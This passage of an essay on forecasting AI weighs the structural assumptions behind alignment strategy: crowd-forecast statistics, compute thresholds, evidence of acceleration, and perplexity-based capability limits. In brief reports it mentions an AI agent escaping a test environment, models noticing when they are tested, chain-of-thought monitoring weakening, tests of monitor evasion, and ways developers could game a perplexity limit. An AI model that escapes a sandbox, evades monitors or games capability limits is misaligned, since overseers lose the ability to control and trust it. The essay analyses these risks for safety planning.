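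The Economist applied this result to AI too readily. It noted that only 5.1% of American companies were using AI to produce goods and services, and suggested "easy come, easy go" as a better guide than the hype cycle. In the following year the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold. The count describes what happened to technologies that had excited people, and it lumps together anything Gartner noticed. It was a reasonable starting point for judging AI in 2024, but by then there was also direct evidence of how fast the models were improving.

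### How many independent opinions a crowd contains

Ascher's warning about shared methods can be put into numbers. Suppose n forecasters estimate the same quantity. Each one's error has the same variance σ² (the average squared error, if nobody is biased in a known direction), and any two errors have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's mistake reveals nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they make the same mistake. The variance of the group's average error is

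σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent forecasters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.3, 900 forecasters (about as many as answered the 2010 survey on the semantic web) are worth 900/(1 + 899 × 0.3), or about 3.3 independent people. Ten forecasters with the same correlation are worth 2.7. A group of any size is worth at most 1/r, which is 3.33 here.

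One outsider can therefore add more than a crowd of insiders. If a new forecaster is as accurate as the others but makes unrelated errors, the total rises from 3.3 to 4.3, provided the new forecast gets its proper weight. Adding a thousand more people from the original group would raise it by less than 0.01. Most of the gain disappears if the outsider is much less accurate than the group, as people with no knowledge of the subject usually are.

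The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. The correlation has to be estimated from past errors on similar questions, not from how closely forecasters agree, since they may agree because they are all right or because they share an error. In recent forecasts about AI, most people were wrong in the same direction, which suggests that their errors were strongly correlated. The formula also assumes that every pair of forecasters is equally correlated. Real groups contain clusters, such as the clients of one research firm, and a survey with several such clusters is worth more than one of the same size with a single cluster.

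### How far a consensus should change a belief

Someone who learns that a field agrees on a claim should ask how often such agreement forms around true claims and how often around false ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, puts this in terms of odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(consensus if true) / P(consensus if false)

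Suppose a planner uses the table to give a claim about mechanism a starting probability of one in three, which is odds of 0.5. Assume that a consensus forms around 60% of the mechanism claims that turn out true and 40% of those that turn out false. A consensus on the claim then multiplies the odds by 60/40 = 1.5, which raises them to 0.75 and the probability to 0.75/1.75, or 43%. That is an increase of about ten percentage points, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

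In a more careful field, where a consensus forms around only 10% of false claims, the ratio is 6, which raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 75%. The majority may be the same size in both fields, but people in the less careful field agree more easily on something false. Shared assumptions, funding and the interests of suppliers can all make that easier. Asking the same people again a month later would add almost no evidence, because the consensus will probably still be there whether the claim is true or false.

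The computing cases are not enough to estimate these two percentages. The first requires a list of true claims that includes ones that few people believed at the time, such as the claim in the early 1980s that neural networks would outperform rules. The second requires a list of false claims that never became popular, which hardly anyone records. Mullany's and The Economist's counts have the same gap because they start from technologies that had already attracted attention.

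The ratio also applies only to the claim the experts agreed on. In 1975, for example, they agreed about office systems but not about the date. Agreement on function probably deserves more weight than agreement on mechanism, if only because a function claim starts from a higher probability. With the same ratio of 1.5, a function claim that starts at 80% rises to 86%.

### Consensus against the lone critic

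None of this is a reason to prefer whoever disagrees with the majority. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the average of its members' squared errors minus the variance of their forecasts, so it is never larger than the members' average. Suppose two people predict scores of 40 and 80 on a test, and the result is 70. Their squared errors are 900 and 100, which average 500, and the variance of their forecasts is 400. The average forecast is 60, and its squared error is 100, which is 500 minus 400.

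So the average can never do worse than a member picked at random, however correlated the errors are. The second forecaster in this example did as well as the average, and in other cases one member will beat it, but that helps only if you can identify that member beforehand. Critics who turn out to be right become famous, and the others are mostly forgotten.

Even famous forecasters are usually right about only part of their subject. In the late 1970s the energy analyst Amory Lovins correctly predicted, against conventional wisdom, that energy use would grow slowly. But he was far off on renewable energy's future market share, according to *Improving Prediction of Energy Futures* in Issues in Science and Technology.

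Sceptics about computing have an especially poor record on function claims. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 people would see that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine (cited in Advisor Perspectives, 2023). Schnaars, who was good at explaining why forecasts failed, made the same sort of mistake. He dismissed videotex, a service that sent pages of information to screens in people's homes, because most consumers had "no strong desire to manipulate checking accounts electronically". He also saw little need for people to see each other during ordinary telephone calls. Online banking and video calls are now common, on devices that people bought mainly for other reasons.

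Schnaars was right that the products of the 1980s would not sell, but he treated customers' reaction to an expensive, clumsy version as their opinion of the function itself. He could have learned to separate the two from the history of the fax machine, which he told in the same book. In 1968, when businesses were using about 4,000 machines for correspondence, one executive predicted that sales would climb to 500,000 within a few years. The machines were expensive and so slow that they could send only ten pages a day. Nearly 20 years later, after prices had fallen and the machines had become much faster, companies and households bought almost 300,000 in a single year.

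In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argues that calling a new product a toy amounts to predicting that the product, people's behaviour or what they care about will not change. Such a prediction needs reasons as much as an optimistic one does. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft carried one person a few hundred metres, and anyone who dismissed it needed a reason to think that later aircraft would do no better.

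Critics of the forecasts in the table did best when they explained why an obstacle would remain as the technology improved. Doctorow's warning about dishonest labels rested on people's incentives, which faster computers did not change. Stoll complained about faults in the internet that engineers could work on, and companies had good reason to pay for that work.

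## What the record implies for alignment strategy

A large part of current alignment work depends on five structural claims about how AI will develop. The table lists each claim's kind and an example of work that would lose much of its value if the claim were false.

| Claim | Kind | Work that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The present paradigm will last until AI is very capable | Mechanism | Research on the inner workings of today's neural networks |
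| Only a few firms with huge computing power will train the best models | Industry | Laws and treaties that apply above a threshold of computing power |
| Progress will leave time to react | Timing | Plans to test each model and fix its faults before building the next |
| AI systems will do much of the alignment research | Function | Plans that leave the hardest problems until AI can help |
| One measure can track capability | Trend | Agreed limits on how capable models may become |

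In the computing cases, most function claims eventually came true, most mechanism claims failed, and no industry claim held in full. Those rates are a starting point for judging the five claims, but by December 2026 there was also direct evidence about each of them.

### The present paradigm

In 2016 Paul Christiano described "prosaic" AI, which would match human abilities by scaling up known machine learning methods, without anyone discovering a new principle of intelligence. He recommended working on how to align such systems, or *prosaic alignment*, even to people who thought them unlikely. Researchers could experiment on existing neural networks but not on a design that nobody had invented, and very capable AI might arrive with little warning if known methods were enough.

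Ten years of progress support Christiano's assumption that the present paradigm will last. Developers have changed the network designs and added reinforcement learning, but the most capable systems are still large neural networks that learn from data. The base rate for mechanism claims, four successes in 12, is probably too pessimistic here. Several of the failures concerned methods that had worked only on small problems, such as hand-written rules, while three of the four successes described better versions of machines that people already used. Christiano's assumption looks more like the successes.

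Many safety methods depend on narrower claims about mechanism, which are less secure. Developers look for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who expects current ways of auditing alignment to get worse as models improve, and models to notice more often that someone is testing them. Pachocki suggested that developers agree to stop at a certain point until they have, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. If he is right, the paradigm could outlast chain-of-thought monitoring, one of the main safety tools designed for it.

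### A few firms with huge computing power

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the computing power used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, it called 10^26 a starting point for regulation. McCandlish now thinks that this threshold alone would miss some capable models, and the company has recommended 10^25 since June.

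The difference matters because far more organisations can reach the lower number. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 32,000 of them would complete 10^26 operations in 90 days, and 3,200 would complete 10^25. At roughly $30,000 each, 3,200 chips would cost about $100 million, which hundreds of companies and most governments could afford.

This directly weakens some safety plans, such as Plan A, which would let developers publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough to be dangerous, or may already be. A commenter replied that McCandlish had referred only to "most" models, so the strongest ones may have used more computing power.

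Economies of scale may still protect the leaders. Davidson explains that many algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones (*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, 2026). In his made-up example, a design called mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small run and 4 in a large one. A small developer who copied such an algorithm would gain much less than a large developer would.

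The industry claim combines two claims, one about who is ahead and one about who can reach a given dangerous level of capability. OpenAI expects models from around the world, including open ones, to come closer to today's frontier and become widely available. The same few firms could stay ahead while this happens. In that case, rules that bind only those firms would control the newest dangers but not the ones that appeared two years earlier.

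### Time to react

OpenAI recently published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which is the error they make in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or seven times as fast. GPT-4o's loss was about 0.90, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.70. Falling from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and about 15 months at the new one.

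Part of the acceleration may be a measurement error. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects this, and that OpenAI admits it tested the models on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, and other measures also show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics.

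The size of the acceleration is much less certain. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index than a model released two months earlier. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Anthropic estimates a 4.3-fold speed-up if the faster trend starts with the model before Mythos Preview, and a 1.9-fold speed-up if it starts one model earlier.

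Companies can also gain time by pausing. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). But at OpenAI's recent rate, a six-week delay holds back as much progress in loss as a ten-month delay would have before 2026. Plans that set aside a fixed number of weeks for safety testing therefore allow less testing for the same amount of progress when progress speeds up.

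### AI that does alignment research

In 2023 OpenAI announced a four-year effort to build an automated alignment researcher. It disbanded the team within a year, but many people still expect AI to solve the alignment problems that humans can't solve in time.

AI already speeds up AI research, but it is hard to tell from outside by how much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testers unusual access but redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and both sides were unsure how to interpret much of it. OpenAI had planned to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything" is not the future we want* reports that the company has since softened that goal to people and AI working in tandem.

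Since forecasters have mostly underestimated AI, the function claim will probably hold. But the plan also needs AI to help with alignment before it becomes dangerous, which depends on whether AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Developers can check a new training method within days by measuring the loss, but nobody has an equally quick and reliable way to check whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

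Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI and a solution to alignment are each eight years away at today's pace of research. If AI speeds up capability research fourfold and alignment research only twofold, dangerous AI arrives in two years, when alignment researchers have done four of their eight years' work. They would have finished just in time if AI had sped up neither field, or both equally.

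### One measure of capability

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely continuations. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that developers' other methods mostly put that intelligence to use. He proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

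On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, used perplexity as the measure in a broader proposal, published in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They could loosen the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

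Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling-law study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI for sharing its data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

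| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

Lower loss is better, so a limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also objected that developers could easily avoid the limit by making the loss look worse without weakening the model. His last objection was that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

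In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of cheating on such a limit. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that contains one, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Companies would also keep inventing better algorithms while the limit held, so progress could jump if the limit were lifted or the algorithms stolen. Larsen et al. still support a limit, because it would slow progress and people could improve the rules later.

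Comparing companies is difficult too. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 100 units. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their errors per token are 0.83 and 0.63, so the second looks closer to any limit. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to object to a simple version of the rule. Dividing the error by the number of characters would remove this distortion.

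Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence of how much a limit would slow progress. It compared open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found that at a fixed perplexity their capability scores rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies under a limit, a year's progress would take about two years, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9. Ivanov doubts that it would hold, because companies that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

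Replacing perplexity with another single number would not fully solve the problem. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units the way the Celsius scale does, so a rise from 140 to 150 on an index need not mean the same improvement as a rise from 150 to 160. Kaplan would track loss together with a capability score after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination would be harder to game, but companies would also find it harder to agree on what counts as reaching a limit.

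### Four ways to weigh such claims

Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2022 that people plan for transformative AI as if it will arrive in a world much like the present one, and called this *nearcasting*. The planner can then ask concrete questions, such as what a leading company should do with a powerful model built by current methods, and repeat the exercise as conditions change. The method suits the case with the least time to prepare. The record supports it over short periods, since someone who extended the trend in paper use from 1975 would have predicted better than the experts until about 2000.

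Nearcasting's main weakness is that it builds in the mistaken assumptions of its time. A nearcaster in 1983 who worried about machines giving dangerous advice would have studied how specialists could inspect and correct a program's rules. That work would have been of little use for language models, which contain no such rules. Nearcasting again later would have corrected the assumption, but the years spent on the earlier work would still have been lost.

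In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did. They distinguish between developing new methods, building products on them, and people adopting those products, and each stage has its own speed. One of their precedents is electricity, which had no clear effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central power station. They therefore favour resilience, meaning better defences and institutions that can recover from harm, over policies designed around superintelligence.

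Critics reply that the most dangerous use of AI needs hardly any diffusion. AI companies can use their own models for research as soon as they finish training them, without waiting for hospitals or banks to change their habits. The objection is strong because the evidence of acceleration comes from inside those companies. Narayanan and Kapoor later narrowed the disagreement. In November 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project jointly wrote in Asterisk that AI would be a normal technology until it reached a very strong form of general intelligence, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The remaining dispute is mostly about when, or whether, AI will get that far.

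Luu doubts that anyone can plan usefully for problems decades away. The futurists with the worst records applied a few big ideas to every subject and rarely examined their own errors. Kurzweil, for example, wrote in 2001 that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would soon rise by more than a year every year. It was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. He has since pushed the date back by more than a year for each year that has passed. Luu sees similar habits in some people who now work on the long-term future. He dismissed a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, which gave about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, because an important number in it had no real basis.

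Luu may well be right about the model, but people who ignore a weak forecast usually assume that little will change. That is also a forecast, and for AI it has been the worse one. Two years after publishing the model, Cotra moved her own median estimate from about 2050 to about 2040. The model's date was too late, and someone who rejected its method and made no preparations would have been further off in the same direction.

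Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making* for cases in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes described the approach in 2003. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model of thousands of possible futures and look for what the futures in which it fails have in common. They then add a safeguard or a condition for changing course and test the plan again. They prefer a plan that does tolerably in most futures to one that does best in the most likely one.

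Analysts can test a plan only against futures they have thought of. In 1983 they might have varied the price of hardware, the number of rules and the supply of specialists, but every future they considered would have included expert systems. Guarding against every future also costs money, and how much is worth spending on each depends on how likely it is.

### An invented example of dividing a budget

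A funder wants to divide a budget between work that assumes the current paradigm and work on alternatives. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the paradigm lasts and *x* the share that goes to work assuming it does. Suppose that only the work that matches the outcome pays off, and that its value is the logarithm of the money spent on it. Doubling the money then always adds the same amount of value, whether it rises from $1 million to $2 million or from $50 million to $100 million. The expected value is

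p × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

Extra money adds value at a rate of p/x if spent on the current paradigm and (1 − p)/(1 − x) if spent on alternatives, where p is the chance that the paradigm lasts and x is its share of the budget. The best division makes these rates equal, which happens when x = p. If the paradigm has a 90% chance of lasting, 10% of the budget should go to alternatives, and if the chance is 60%, 40% should.

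Misjudging the probability does fairly little damage. A funder who assumes 90% when the right figure is 60% loses as much expected value as if they had thrown away 27% of the budget. Assuming 60% when the right figure is 90% is equivalent to throwing away 20%. Someone who can't decide between the two figures should use their average, 75%, because expected value is linear in *p*.

An equal split minimizes the worst possible loss, so it is the right choice under one simple version of robust planning. At 90%, it does only as well as the best division would with a 31% smaller budget.

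The shares depend heavily on the other assumptions.

| Assumption | Share for alternatives if p = 0.9 | Share for alternatives if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic returns, no overlap | 10% | 40% |
| Success is worth three times as much if the paradigm ends | 25% | 67% |
| A fifth of the work on the current paradigm is still useful if it ends | 0% | 25% |
| Half of that work is still useful | 0% | 0% |
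| Value is proportional to spending | 0% | 0% |

The best split of the budget depends most on how much of the work on the current paradigm would still be useful after a change. If that fraction is *s*, the best share for that work is p/(1 − s), up to the whole budget. So a funder should estimate how much of today's research would survive a change before debating whether *p* is 0.6 or 0.9. For instance, methods for testing a system from the outside might survive, while maps of one network's internal structure probably would not.

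How long an alternative takes to develop can matter more than any of this. Suppose the funder will learn in three years whether the paradigm is ending and will then have three more years before very capable AI arrives. One alternative takes five years to develop, costs 5 units and is worth 100 if it turns out to be necessary. Even with only a 10% chance of that, its expected value is 10, and it has to start now to be ready in time. Another alternative has the same cost and value but takes two years, and there is a 40% chance that it will be necessary. Starting it now costs 5 for certain, while waiting costs 2 on average, because the funder pays only if the need arises, and gives the same benefit. So the second project can wait, even though it is more likely to be necessary than the first.

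Whether a decision can be reversed can also matter more than how likely it is to be right. Suppose a company is 95% sure that publishing a model's weights would do no harm. Publishing brings a benefit of 10 if the company is right and a harm of 100 if it is wrong, so the expected value is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5. A year of testing would show whether the company is right but reduce the benefit to 8, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 and the company should wait. If it could withdraw the model and so limit the harm to 10, then at the same 95% confidence, publishing immediately would be worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, and it should go ahead.

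### Rules from the record, and where each would have misled

The best default for forecasting a measured quantity is to extend its recent trend and give a range based on past forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond's tests support this, and halving the forecasts of AI progress made most of them less accurate. The rule would have misled a chip designer who extended the trend in clock speed in 2001 without knowing that it depended on falling voltages. The comparable question for AI is whether developers can keep buying more chips and finding better algorithms.

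Claims about what AI will do deserve more trust than claims about how it will do it, so safeguards that work for several kinds of AI are worth extra effort. But some claims about how AI will work turn out to be right, as when Halevy and colleagues at Google recommended learning from unlabelled text in 2009. A funder who discounted that claim because it was about mechanism, and split the money evenly between it and hand-built ontologies, would have wasted half of it.

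When many experts agree, their shared assumptions matter more than their number, and an outsider with different assumptions can add more than another insider. But outsiders can also make forecasts less accurate. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, averaging the specialists' AI forecasts with the superforecasters' would have cut the probability given to the actual results from about 25% to 17%.

Planners should decide in advance which observation would make them change course. In late 2024 the obvious candidate was that gains from pretraining had levelled off, but a planner who took this to mean the end of fast progress would have relaxed a month before OpenAI announced o3. The observation was correct, since Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But reinforcement learning was meanwhile improving the models. A warning sign should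 therefore measure what a model can do, as well as one of the inputs that produce it.

Work that takes years has to start before the need for it is certain. Japan's Fifth Generation project started early in this way, but it spent ten years on computers designed to run logic programs, and ordinary processors overtook them. Starting early is safest for things that would be needed for several kinds of AI, such as trained researchers, secure data centres and inspectors with legal powers.

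The case for reversible decisions also has an exception when companies need to rely on each other's commitments, and this affects the 2026 proposals. Chip suppliers made expensive commitments to the industry's roadmap years in advance, and each could rely on it because the others had committed too. A supplier that kept every option open would have missed the next generation of chips. Similarly, a company that can abandon a capability limit at any time can correct a badly chosen one, but it gives its rivals little reason to hold back.
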